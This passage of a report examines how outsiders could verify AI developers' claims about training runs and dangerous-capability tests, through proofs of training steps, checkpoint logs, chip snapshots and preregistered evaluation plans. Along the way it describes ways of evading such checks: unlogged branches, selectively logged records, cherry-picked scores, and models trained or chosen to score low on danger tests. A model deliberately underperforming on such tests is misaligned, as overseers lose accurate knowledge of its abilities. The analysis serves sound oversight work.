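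The formula does not include the length of the run, which the developer declares publicly along with the training schedule. The developer can also add a binding limit on the number of steps, as described below.

#### The first step

At this point, the hash is, in the paper's words, "a signed declaration of intent with no tie to physical work". The *genesis proof* supplies that tie. After the developer publishes h_commit, the auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them, starting from w₀, and proves that the items belong to the dataset and that the step followed arch_spec. The developer can't prepare the step in advance because it doesn't know which items the auditor will pick.

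The main protocol and the formal definition in an appendix seem to differ on whether this also dates the training. In the main protocol, the weights after this step become the first link of the public record of the run, so everything later would depend on the auditor's choice. The appendix instead derives every training batch from the developer's committed seed. The genesis step then seems to be a separate trial, and the auditor's choice would date only that trial.

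#### Sampled steps

During training, the developer's machines compute Merkle roots for six arrays of intermediate results in each layer at every step, and add the roots to a public chain of hashes. The auditor also commits to a random seed by publishing its hash before training, and reveals the seed only after signing the last entry of the chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the auditor checks, so the auditor can't change its selection later.

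For each selected step, the developer reloads the weights, repeats the step and feeds the requested numbers to a small public checking program. The program confirms that the numbers match the published roots and, for example, that a given output is the sum of the right products. Most of the reduction in computation comes from not having the program repeat the whole step. Earlier analysts had estimated the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at a factor of about 500,000.

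By default, the auditor checks 4,605 numbers in an array. If the developer falsified 1% of the array, each check would have a 99% chance of landing on a genuine number. The probability that every check misses the falsified numbers would then be 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

That tiny number applies only to an array the auditor has already chosen to inspect, and only to falsification on that scale. If one number is false in an array of 2,048 by 16,384, the same check finds it about once in 7,300 attempts. The choice of which steps to inspect matters more. If 1% of all steps are false and the auditor samples 1,000 steps, the sample misses all the false ones with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. But if only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, a sample of the same size misses it 99% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this and call the method "detection-grade".

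Proving a thousand steps in full would also be expensive. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, they estimate that proving one complete step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. A thousand would cost $14 million, on a training run that costs $100 million. Their suggested budget for challenges is only $326,000, which pays for ten complete steps and 10,600 narrower checks. If a developer falsified 1% of its steps, checking ten complete steps would expose it about 10% of the time. The narrower checks raise that chance by an amount that depends on where in the step the false numbers are.

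#### Watching the network

The developer produces all the hashes described so far and could invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place. The design therefore has the auditor install a passive device on the cables between the developer's machines to hash the traffic. When the developer reveals a number that one machine sent to another, it has to show that the same number appears both in its own record and in the message the device hashed.

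The device cannot monitor data that stays inside a machine, where groups of GPUs exchange a lot of it over their own links. A weaker version uses network cards with signed software instead. Developers could adopt this version sooner, but a well-resourced attacker might subvert it. Nobody has yet found a stable way to match the bytes on the cable to the numbers in the model.

#### Limits fixed in advance

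The developer can also commit to claims about the whole run by adding a fourth term, H(ex_ante_claims), to h_commit. It might promise that the run will include no reinforcement learning, or that a public classifier will flag no more than a given share of the data. The example that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues develop furthest is a ceiling on computation. Each step proof carries a running total,

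F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with the condition F(t) ≤ F_max,

where f(t) is the number of operations that arch_spec implies for step t. Take a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act starts to treat a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, and suppose each step uses 2.5 × 10²⁰. Step 40,000 exactly reaches the ceiling. The machines can still carry out step 40,001, but the developer can't produce a valid proof for it.

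A running total is accurate only if its inputs are, so the design includes separate checks against undercounting. If the model is wider than declared, its weights don't fit the committed tree. If the developer takes extra steps, the network device counts more messages than the record allows. If the developer trains on α times the declared data, only a share 1/α of the inputs will match the committed dataset, and Q random checks will detect the excess with probability 1 − α^(−Q). For ten times the data, two checks give a 99% chance of detection. For 10% more data, the same chance requires 49 checks. Enforcing a computation ceiling this way looks like the most practical use of the design. The paper estimates that it would cost $15,000 to $25,000, far less than checking everything else about the run.

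#### Cost and readiness

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of that comes from forcing a fixed order of addition. They measured this part on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight GPUs, where it slowed training by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens (word pieces) and by 8.2% with 8,192. The slowdown was still growing at that length, and they did not report results for longer texts. They estimate that hashing would add 0.5% to 1.5%. Large runs often also split single operations across the GPUs in a machine, where the available ways to force a fixed order reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. The team proposes custom software for this but has not built it.

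Storage is another constraint. One copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping the weights from 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large cluster. Keeping them from every step of a 100,000-step run would take a thousand times as much, so the developer would have to recreate old steps from stored checkpoints, or the auditor would have to finish with each part of the run before the developer deletes it.

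The scheme has been designed but not fully demonstrated. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, around mid-2029, if work on 13 open problems goes well. One of these problems is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the computation that turns errors into weight adjustments) for a full language model in the number format that GPUs use, which nobody has done. The target is a model with a million parameters, tiny by current standards, and they say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

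The design also covers only the first phase of training, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, reinforcement learning, or runs spread over several data centres. Developers of the largest models use all three, so even a working version would leave out much of their current training.

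#### When the specification has to change

The checking program rejects any operation that arch_spec doesn't declare. Some things may vary during a run, such as the factor that many training programs use to keep very small numbers from rounding to zero, but only by a rule already in the specification.

Neither the appendix on the format nor the one on security has a procedure for amending the specification. Suppose training becomes unstable at step 30,000 and the developer wants to lower the learning rate, or a data file turns out to be corrupt, or the developer moves the run to a newer type of GPU. Unless the plan allowed for the change, the next proof fails. The auditor must also treat a missing file, a late proof or a failed repetition as non-compliance, and may not pick another step instead. This keeps a developer from backing out once it sees which steps the auditor wants.

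It is hard on honest developers, though. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors in a run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, and nobody can tell a single such error from deliberate tampering.

A developer in this position could end the run, publish a new h_commit with the current weights as w₀, and continue training under the new specification. The formula allows this, but the running total of computation would restart from zero. The auditor would have to link the two commitments and add the old total to the new one, and the design has no field for the link or the old total.

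## Checkpoint schedules and selective logging

An auditor can repeat a stretch of training only if the developer provides the checkpoints from its start and end. A developer with something to hide can therefore leave out records, which is easier than forging them. Tamper-evident logs offer little protection against this selective logging. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, lists completeness as a non-goal. It protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that all events will reach it.

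Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signing and chaining log entries can't reveal actions that a company never logged. Suppose a company writes its own log and can leave things out. In one history, its AI agent sends two emails, and a person approves both. In another, the agent also sends a third email that nobody approves, and the company doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, including the signatures. An auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both cases, so the auditor can never safely conclude that a person approved every email. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

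The proof doesn't apply to entries listed in a checkpoint schedule, though it still holds for everything else. If the developer promised 50 checkpoints and the log has 37, anyone can see that 13 are missing.

### Numbered and chained entries

The record of a scheduled run has one entry for each checkpoint. An entry contains its own number, the training step, the hash of the checkpoint, the time, and the hash of the entry before it:

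eᵢ = H(i ‖ stepᵢ ‖ wᵢ ‖ timeᵢ ‖ eᵢ₋₁)

Here i is the entry's number and wᵢ is the checkpoint's hash. If someone edits entry 12, its hash changes, and the hash stored in entry 13 no longer matches.

The first log entry has no previous entry to link to. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working log of events in a model's lifecycle that uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of that link. A developer with a pre-run commitment should use the timestamped hash of its plan instead. Every later entry then depends on that plan, so the developer can't later attach the log to a different plan.

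Checking such a chain takes little work. The checker in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break, identifying it as a gap in the numbering, a wrong link or an altered entry. The system can also erase the confidential contents of old entries while keeping their hashes, so the chain can still be verified. Developers would probably want this for long-lived records.

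A removed entry leaves a gap in the numbers that an auditor can see. An entry that the developer never wrote leaves no gap, because the next entry gets the next number. To notice that omission, the auditor needs the schedule, which assigns entry 15 to step 30,000 and entry 16 to step 32,000.

The chain is weakest at its end because, as *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, points out, cutting a valid chain short leaves another valid chain. A log that stops at entry 15 could belong to a run that is still going, one that the developer abandoned at step 30,000, or one that continued and produced an alarming model. *BioFirewall* addresses this by letting the checker compare the log with an entry count and a final hash stored elsewhere.

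A training plan can require a closing entry for every run, including abandoned ones. The entry would give the last step, the number of log entries, the reason for stopping and what happened to the weights. It needs a deadline, because a developer could otherwise claim for years that an abandoned run was only slow. For the same reason, the plan should require a dated entry about once a week stating which step the run has reached, even when no checkpoint is due.

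The hashes also have to leave the developer's control during the run. A developer that keeps the whole chain on its own servers can rewrite it from any point and recompute every later hash. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, periodically signs the latest hash or deposits it with a separate trusted service. With deposits, a developer can hide at most the work done since the last one, so depositing each hash when its checkpoint falls due limits what it can hide to one checkpoint interval.

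### How many checkpoints to re-check

A record with no gaps can still contain false checkpoints. To re-check one, the auditor repeats the training since the checkpoint before it.

Take a run of 100,000 steps with 50 scheduled checkpoints, one every 2,000 steps, and suppose the developer has falsified three of them. The auditor picks which ones to re-check at random, after all the hashes are on record. With N checkpoints, of which k are false, and n re-checks,

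P(catching at least one) = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that every re-check lands on a genuine checkpoint. For ten re-checks, this gives

1 − C(47, 10) / C(50, 10) = 1 − (40 × 39 × 38) / (50 × 49 × 48) = 49.6%.

| Checkpoints re-checked | Chance of catching at least one of three | Share of the run repeated |
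|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.6% | 20% |
| 20 | 79.3% | 40% |
| 31 | 95.1% | 62% |

If only one checkpoint is false, ten re-checks find it 20% of the time.

These figures understate the chance of detection a little. A false checkpoint usually spoils the stretch after it as well, because training from false weights doesn't lead to the next true checkpoint. Three false checkpoints that are neither adjacent nor at the end of the run spoil six stretches, and ten re-checks have a 75.8% chance of catching at least one of them.

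Few auditors can afford to repeat a fifth of a large training run, but saving checkpoints more often makes much better use of the same computation. Suppose the developer saves 500 checkpoints, one every 200 steps, and again falsifies 6% of them. By repeating 20% of the run, the auditor can re-check 100 checkpoints and has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one false one. But if the developer falsifies only one of the 500, the auditor will still miss it 80% of the time.

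The closer schedule also needs ten times the storage, for the optimiser's stored values as well as the weights.

### Which omissions a schedule exposes

The schedule lets an auditor spot a skipped checkpoint as soon as its entry is overdue. The developer may say that a disk failed, which does happen, so the plan should require an entry even for a failed save. The auditor can then rerun training from the last good checkpoint for 4,000 steps instead of 2,000. If the result matches the next recorded checkpoint, the missing one probably didn't matter.

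A developer might also send outside testers a weaker checkpoint than the one it promised. Say the plan names checkpoint 50, but the developer sends checkpoint 35, which has had less training and scores lower on a test of dangerous capabilities. Testers who receive the weights can hash them and find that they match entry 35. This check isn't possible for testers who can only send questions to a model on the developer's servers, so the schedule doesn't help them detect the substitution.

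*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a possible remedy, in which a protected area of the chip would hash the weights and code during the test so that the hashes could be compared with those from training and from the released product. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take one to four years to develop. Even then, the developer could test the right weights with settings that lower the model's performance, so the evaluation plan has to specify the settings.

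An unlogged branch leaves no gap in the log. The developer can copy checkpoint 30 and train the copy on other data while the main run produces all 50 entries. If the developer later releases the branch's model, an auditor with access to the weights will find that they match no entry. If the developer only uses the model internally, or learns something from it and deletes it, the schedule won't reveal the branch.

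The plan can at least require every branch to start its own chain, with the hash of the parent checkpoint in the first entry. Hiding a branch would then breach the plan, and an employee could report it. Internal logs could help such an employee, although the company would still hold them itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, includes a plan to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for problems.

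A checkpoint schedule can expose a restart only if the hashes leave the developer's control during the run. Suppose a run reaches step 40,000, a safety test goes badly, and the developer goes back to step 30,000 and continues with different data. If it has already deposited the hashes for steps 32,000 to 40,000, the new hashes for those steps will conflict with them, and the developer will have to explain why. Honest developers also restart runs, so the plan needs a proper way to record restarts. If the developer deposits all the hashes at the end, it can drop the first attempt without anyone knowing. A restart from step 31,900 back to 30,000 falls between two checkpoints, so the only sign of it would be that the interval took about twice as long as its neighbours.

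A checkpoint schedule cannot expose a run that the developer never registered, because no entry was due for it. Detecting such a run takes outside evidence, such as an account of all the computing power the developer used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says the developer could complete that account only by disclosing all its workloads.

### Snapshots taken by the chips

The chips that do the training could provide outside evidence too. This idea comes from Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which is mainly about governments enforcing rules on very large training runs. It works as follows:

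1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly stops the chip and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip holds in memory.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. It stores the hash where nothing else can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
3. The inspector picks chips at random from a register of chip owners, reads their hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
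4. For every hash, the developer has to identify the training run that produced those weights and supply a record of it.
5. The two sides repeat parts of that run on computers they both trust, to check that the record really leads to those weights.

Snapshots have to come at random times because a developer that knew when the next one was due could swap in harmless weights just before it. A published checkpoint schedule has this weakness, so the auditor has to re-check the training between checkpoints.

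Snapshots can also reveal work that a schedule misses. The developer has to account for every hash on an inspected chip, even one from a small experiment. A hidden branch, an erased restart or an unregistered run could leave hashes that match no declared run.

Shavit would also make every run start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed, so a developer couldn't declare one long run as several short ones. At the start of training, the chip would log a hash of the developer's settings and data, which would prove that the plan came before the snapshots.

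Smaller training runs take more inspections to catch. Suppose the limit is about 10²⁵ operations, and a developer with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips secretly trains to twice that. Only snapshots from the second half are incriminating, because the developer could have stopped legally at the limit. To finish that half in 30 days, it needs at least 3,800 chips. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have recorded at least one. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, so inspecting 63 chips a month, or about 770 a year, gives a 90% chance of finding some. A limit the size of GPT-3's training run, about 30 times smaller, would require over 24,000 inspections a year.

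Shavit's scheme assumes that the chips run only signed firmware, block rollbacks to older versions, and can prove remotely which version they are running. The firmware must also be able to identify which part of the memory holds the weights. An owner with unlimited physical access could probably defeat these protections, so the scheme relies on inspectors finding the damage afterwards. Some chips would have to be exempt, because nobody had a reliable way to distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling. The guarantee covers only chips the owner lets the inspector monitor. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the necessary security features.

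Later assessments are cautious. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated weight logging on chips as moderately feasible, with one to five years of development. They thought it was probably worth trying even on existing chips. They were less confident that a developer could prove its record is the true one. They were unsure whether any method would withstand a determined cheat, and thought it might be impossible to show that no other record could have produced the same weights.

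Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifies Shavit's scheme as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Some of the parts exist, since the H100 already checks that its firmware is signed and can report on its own state. Ansari sees a substantial gap between these features and protection against a hostile government. The paper also finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute. None has an independent technical way to check whether developers have disclosed the relevant runs.

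### Testing intervals in safety frameworks

Nine of the twelve developer safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 stated when or how often the company would test its models. The exceptions were those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. The usual promise to test "during training" is much looser than a checkpoint schedule, since a single test at any point would satisfy it.

Some of the frameworks' other promises depend on testing at the right time. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the company's "Critical" level of dangerous ability. The company can keep that promise only if it tests often enough to notice when a model in training reaches that level.

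Anthropic's framework is the only one with a publicly disclosed missed deadline. Its first version, from September 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late. It said the delay had let its teams get better at drawing out the model's abilities, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation is plausible and the delay was short, but Anthropic found the lapse in its own review, announced it together with the longer interval, and was the only judge of whether the delay was harmless.

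The same review discussed the old policy's sixfold "scaling buffer", a compute margin meant to ensure that a model wouldn't outgrow its last test before the next one. Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It couldn't confidently predict a larger model's capabilities with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

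Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. Its main interval is for reporting. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, which covers all its publicly released models and some internal ones and includes the results of their evaluations. Two further rules depend on gains in ability or risk:

- When the company releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes an analysis of that model.
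- When it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, from misalignment or from automating research, it publishes an analysis within 30 days.

None of these timing rules is tied to training steps or compute, so a developer could follow them all without testing at any particular point in a run.

The rules also differ in how easily an outsider could notice a breach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August, so the next one is due by the end of February 2027, and outsiders will be able to tell if it is late. The 30-day period starts when the company makes a determination about an internal model, which outsiders don't see, and a company that put off the determination would not miss the deadline. The policy also provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The reviewer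 could check the 30-day rule much more easily if the company logged the date and result of every internal test as it happened.

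## Evaluation plans and tests chosen after the results

A checkpoint log can show that a developer tested checkpoint 50 on the promised date. But if the evaluation plan reads only "test for hacking ability", the developer can still wait for the scores before choosing which test, prompt and scoring rule to report. The plan has to specify all three in advance.

### What an evaluation plan must fix

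Suppose a developer tests a new model on 200 hacking tasks, and a score of 45% or more would oblige it to add stricter safeguards. A developer that would rather avoid the safeguards can use any choice the plan leaves open:

| What the plan should fix | What a developer can do if the plan leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Tests and their versions | Run three hacking tests and report the one with the lowest score |
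| Checkpoint | Test an earlier, weaker checkpoint, or one trained to refuse such tasks |
| Prompts and tools | Give the model terse instructions and no way to run code |
| Attempts per task | Count only the first attempt, although an attacker could try many times |
| Scoring | Give no credit for a break-in that lacks the final step |
| Exclusions | Drop solved tasks as "leaked" or "mislabelled" |
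| Stopping point | End the test when the running score dips below the line |
| Decision rule | Move the line, or call the result inconclusive |

Small changes in scoring can move a result across the threshold. If the model solves 100 of the 200 tasks, excluding just 19 of the solved ones lowers its score to 81 out of 181, or 44.8%. If it instead solves 84 tasks, fails 96 and refuses 20, it scores 42% when refusals count as failures and 46.7% when the developer leaves them out. Both rules are defensible, so a reader needs to know that the developer chose one before seeing whether it put the score above or below the threshold.

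The number of attempts matters even more. A model that solves a task on 10% of its attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Unstated settings can also make a score hard to reproduce when nobody is cheating. In *Why ML accuracy numbers are unfalsifiable*, sk8ordie84 describes trying to reproduce a model's published score of 67% on HumanEval, a coding test, and getting 54%. The model's documentation included the test, the metric and a hash of the checkpoint, but not whether the team had used the original 164 problems or a cleaned set of 161, or how much randomness it had allowed in the answers. This is one person's anecdote about an unnamed model, but any reader of a system card could ask the same questions.

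Some published lists go beyond the table. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents that do research, also requires the plan to fix the budgets, the baseline for comparison and the rule for selecting which output to score. Reuel and colleagues include a check before the run that the tasks and scoring code work, and a record of the score the evaluators expect. A developer that measures 10% then has a reason to look for a fault in the set-up if it predicted 30%, but not if it predicted 10%.

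The plan also needs a rule for setting aside a whole test. Anthropic, for example, gave saturation as one reason for calling its influence-campaign result inconclusive. A rule for saturation could set a numerical threshold, such as no longer counting a test once two earlier models have scored above 90% on it.

### The arithmetic of picking the best result

Take a model that truly solves 50% of hacking tasks of this kind, which puts it five points over the line. Its score on any one set of tasks will vary by luck. For n tasks and a true rate p, the typical size of the error is

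√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points.

A score of 45% is therefore only 1.4 typical errors below the truth. The exact chance that the model solves fewer than 90 of the 200 tasks is 6.9%. (The usual bell-curve approximation gives about 8%.)

If the developer runs several independent tests and reports only the lowest score, the chance of a false all-clear is 1 − (1 − 0.069)ᵏ, where k is the number of tests:

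| Tests run | Chance that at least one falls below 45% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 76% |

Using the approximate 8%, the figure for ten tests is 56%. The lowest of ten scores averages about 44.6%, so a developer that always reports it will understate this model's ability by more than five points on average.

Stopping early has a similar effect. After 50 tasks, the same model has a 24% chance of scoring below 45%. A developer that checks the score at that point, and stops if it is below 45%, has already more than tripled its chance of a false all-clear.

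The table's figures apply when every test uses a fresh set of tasks. Developers more often re-run the same tasks, and then scores vary less between runs, because a task that is easy for the model stays easy. In the extreme case, the model always solves half of the tasks and never the rest, so every run scores exactly 50% and the developer has no differing scores to choose from. In a milder case, it solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A single run then scores below 45% about 0.7% of the time, and at least one of ten runs does so about 7% of the time, compared with 51% when each run uses fresh tasks.

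Shared tasks offer much less protection when the developer changes the prompt or the tools between runs. The scores then differ because some set-ups really get less out of the model. The lowest score comes from the weakest set-up, and adding more tasks does not change that.

A plan can limit the damage with a stricter decision rule. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, an agent's improvement counts only if the lower end of its confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data) reaches a minimum set in advance. A danger test could similarly require the upper end of the interval to be below 45%. With a one-sided 95% limit, a model would pass only if it solved at most 78 of the 200 tasks. A model with a true rate of 50% does that about once in 850 tests, and has about a 1.2% chance of doing it at least once in ten tests.

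However, safer models are also more likely to fail under the stricter rule. A model with a true rate of 40% would pass the simple 45% rule about nine times in ten, but the stricter rule only about four times in ten. Raising that to nine in ten would take more than 800 tasks, and good hacking tasks take a lot of work to make.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* also has a rule about abandoned tests. The plan sets a total allowance for error, and every audit that someone starts uses up part of it, even if nobody finishes it. A developer following this rule could not abandon a test that was going badly and start again with the full allowance.

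### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known evidence that AI companies pick among results comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models using a score calculated from users' votes. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could privately test several unreleased versions there and publish only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested from January to March 2025, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. In the same period, they counted ten from Google and none from academic labs.

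To test how much this helped, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release based on internal measures. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the gap between the two identical copies is ordinary statistical noise, since their margins of error overlap. It puts the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks towards zero as users cast new votes. It adds that any provider may test private versions, capacity permitting.

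The point about noise doesn't justify the practice, because a company can exploit noise by choosing the higher of two scores. LMArena has the better case on the size of the gain. The larger figures in *The Leaderboard Illusion* come from a simulation in which the gain depends on how much the researchers assume the versions differ. The paper also puts the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, which is hard to reconcile. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

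Both sides agree that publishing only the best score creates a bias. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still allows private versions and lets companies withdraw them. If a model was first tested in private, the site labels its score preliminary until enough users have voted on the public release. Once a test of a public model has begun, the site will not pause or end it.

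New votes help because they arrive after the company has made its choice. A test for dangerous capabilities with a fixed set of tasks gets no new data, so the plan has to hold some tasks back. If the developer picks a result from several runs, it then has to repeat the test on the reserved tasks. In the earlier example, a model that scored below 45% by luck would have only a 7% chance of doing so again on 200 new tasks.

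### Plans fixed before the model exists

Another way to prevent this kind of choice is to fix the whole test before the model is available. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tried this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* for research that uses language models to label data. Researchers can easily "p-hack" such studies by rewording the prompt or changing the settings until the labels support the conclusion they want. Under the protocol, researchers settle the procedure using current models and register it, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the study on the first eligible model released after registration.

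They tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers:

- **Peer reviews.** A model labels 100 scientific reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. They date from before chatbots were widely available, so the share written by AI should be zero.
- **Food diaries.** A model compares 100 pairs of consecutive days and says which day had fewer calories. Nobody had changed the participants' diets, so the second day should be lower about half the time.

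The researchers wrote 11 configurations, which differed in wording, examples, randomness settings and whether the model saw one item or ten at once. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of the pairs. The plan was to retry each unusable answer once with the same settings and then drop it, and to discard any model that gave unusable answers more than half the time.

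After running the configurations on 14 models, they registered the plan on 25 March 2026. Six eligible models came out over the next nine weeks. For each successful hack, they checked whether the same configuration still worked on the next model to be released:

| | Successful hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 (73%) |
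| First model after registration, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks when the researchers assumed that a schemer would register the most promising configuration, and at least 50% when they analyzed each company's models separately. When they built a real difference into the food diaries, the next model detected it about as often as the same model did in a repeat run.

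The food-diary result partly reflects the low threshold for a successful hack. Someone who tosses 100 coins gets at least 53 heads 31% of the time, so many of these "hacks" were probably luck. Of the successful hacks, 27% carried over to the next model, hardly more than the roughly 24% of all usable results in that task that met the threshold. In the peer-review task, only 12% of results met the threshold but 26% of hacks carried over, so some of those prompts did have a lasting effect.

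The seven hacks in the last row of the table come from GPT 5.4, which was not on the registered list of earlier models. Readers can spot this because the plan is on file, and Thomas and colleagues disclose that they added the model for completeness. The addition did not make their results look better, since the five hacks that worked on the previous model, GPT 5.3, all failed on the first new model.

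Waiting for a new model is not enough without the commitment. Four of the six later models still had at least one configuration that produced a false result, so a researcher free to search the configurations would have found it. The wait is short, with a median of about ten days between releases.

An AI developer could follow the same approach by registering its prompts, tools and scoring before the final checkpoint exists. But unlike a researcher, a developer controls how the next model is trained and could train it to do badly on the registered tasks, so the developer should not know the exact tasks in advance. An outside tester could keep them secret, or they could be drawn from a large pool using a random value released after training.

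### PREP-Eval

PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, covers a test from the first idea to the final report. It has six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The evaluators write down why they are testing, what they are testing, what would count as success and how much uncertainty they can accept.
2. **Evaluation design.** They compare the available methods, justify the one they choose and specify how they will analyse the data.
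3. **Project plan.** They set out the stages, timeline and resources, then register everything so far in a time-stamped repository.
4. **Data collection.** They run a pilot, fix any problems and collect the full data.
5. **Data analysis.** They look for unexpected patterns, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. **Conclusions and review.** They draw conclusions, decide what to do next and file a final report alongside the registration.

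Evaluators thus register the plan at the end of phase 3, before they collect any data. They can publish it or share it only with a review board or another trusted party. Carro and colleagues prefer that someone comment on the plan at this stage. A team that has secretly finished the test already will have trouble making even a minor change that a reviewer requests.

Deviations from the registered plan are expected and allowed under PREP-Eval. Evaluators can adjust the plan after the pilot in phase 4, and the analysis in phase 5 after a first look at the data. The original registration stays on file, and evaluators must explain every departure from it in the final report. A team can therefore still change its analysis to suit the results, but readers can see the change and have to judge the explanation themselves.

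Marincat's sixty-system study illustrates how difficult that can be. After the tests but before declaring the verdict, Marincat corrected a number in the registered file list from 1,224 to 2,448. The scoring program and the sixty results did not change, and the correction looks harmless. But Marincat had already seen outcomes by then, because of the early scoring that broke the plan. The disclosure lets readers connect the two facts, but they can't tell from it what correction Marincat would have made without seeing outcomes.

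PREP-Eval has one important gap as a safety commitment. The evaluators define success in phase 1, but they choose the next step, such as further training or deployment, in phase 6, after they know the results. A developer that wants a binding plan would have to make that choice earlier and write the decision rule into the registration.

The protocol also suggests that developers who test at several checkpoints name one set of tests for tracking progress during development and another for the finished model. If they used the same test throughout, they could end up adjusting the training until the model did well on it, or badly if it was a test for dangerous capabilities.

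### PRML

PRML, the file format used by falsify, focuses on the pass mark alone. A PRML file has nine required fields: the format version, an identifier, the creation time, the metric, the comparator (such as "at least"), the threshold, the dataset with its hash, the random seed and the name of whoever makes the claim.

The user locks the file by hashing it, and can then publish the whole file or, with a sealed option, only the hash and its timestamp. After the test, the user enters the score, and the tool gives one of three verdicts:

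- **PASS:** the file is unchanged and the score meets the threshold.
- **FAIL:** the file is unchanged and the score does not meet the threshold.
- **TAMPERED:** the file no longer matches its hash, so the tool does not judge the score.

The required fields don't include the evaluation's prompts, tools, number of attempts, exclusions or stopping point, and the fields for the model's name and hash are optional. A developer could lock a threshold of 85%, try five prompts on two checkpoints, enter the best score and receive a verdict of PASS.

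Öztürk's *falsify-inspect* (2026), an add-on for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, also records the model version and the number of test items. Its documentation warns that the tool does not require users to publish every claim they register. Someone could register ten claims and publish only the ones that passed.

PRML's documentation acknowledges that the format does not prove a result true, only that the claim was fixed before anyone could quietly rewrite it. The tool accepts whatever score the user types in. Recent versions include a command for linking a plan to a run, but the tool still prints a warning that a receipt does not show when the run took place.

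PRML has seen little adoption so far. As of November 2026, an OECD catalogue of AI tools and the UK institute's page of extensions both list PRML software, but the project describes such listings as a way for people to find it, not as adoption. The project wrote all four existing implementations. In May 2026, it locked a prediction that at least three outside contributors would join within 14 days. None did, and the project published the failed prediction.

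The tool has worked as intended in at least one real test, which the project ran itself to examine how well a watermark for AI-written text survives attempts to remove it. The project locked six pass marks on 11 October 2026, before the main run, and later reported that 8 of 12 outcomes met them and 4 did not.

### Tying a score to the weights and the plan

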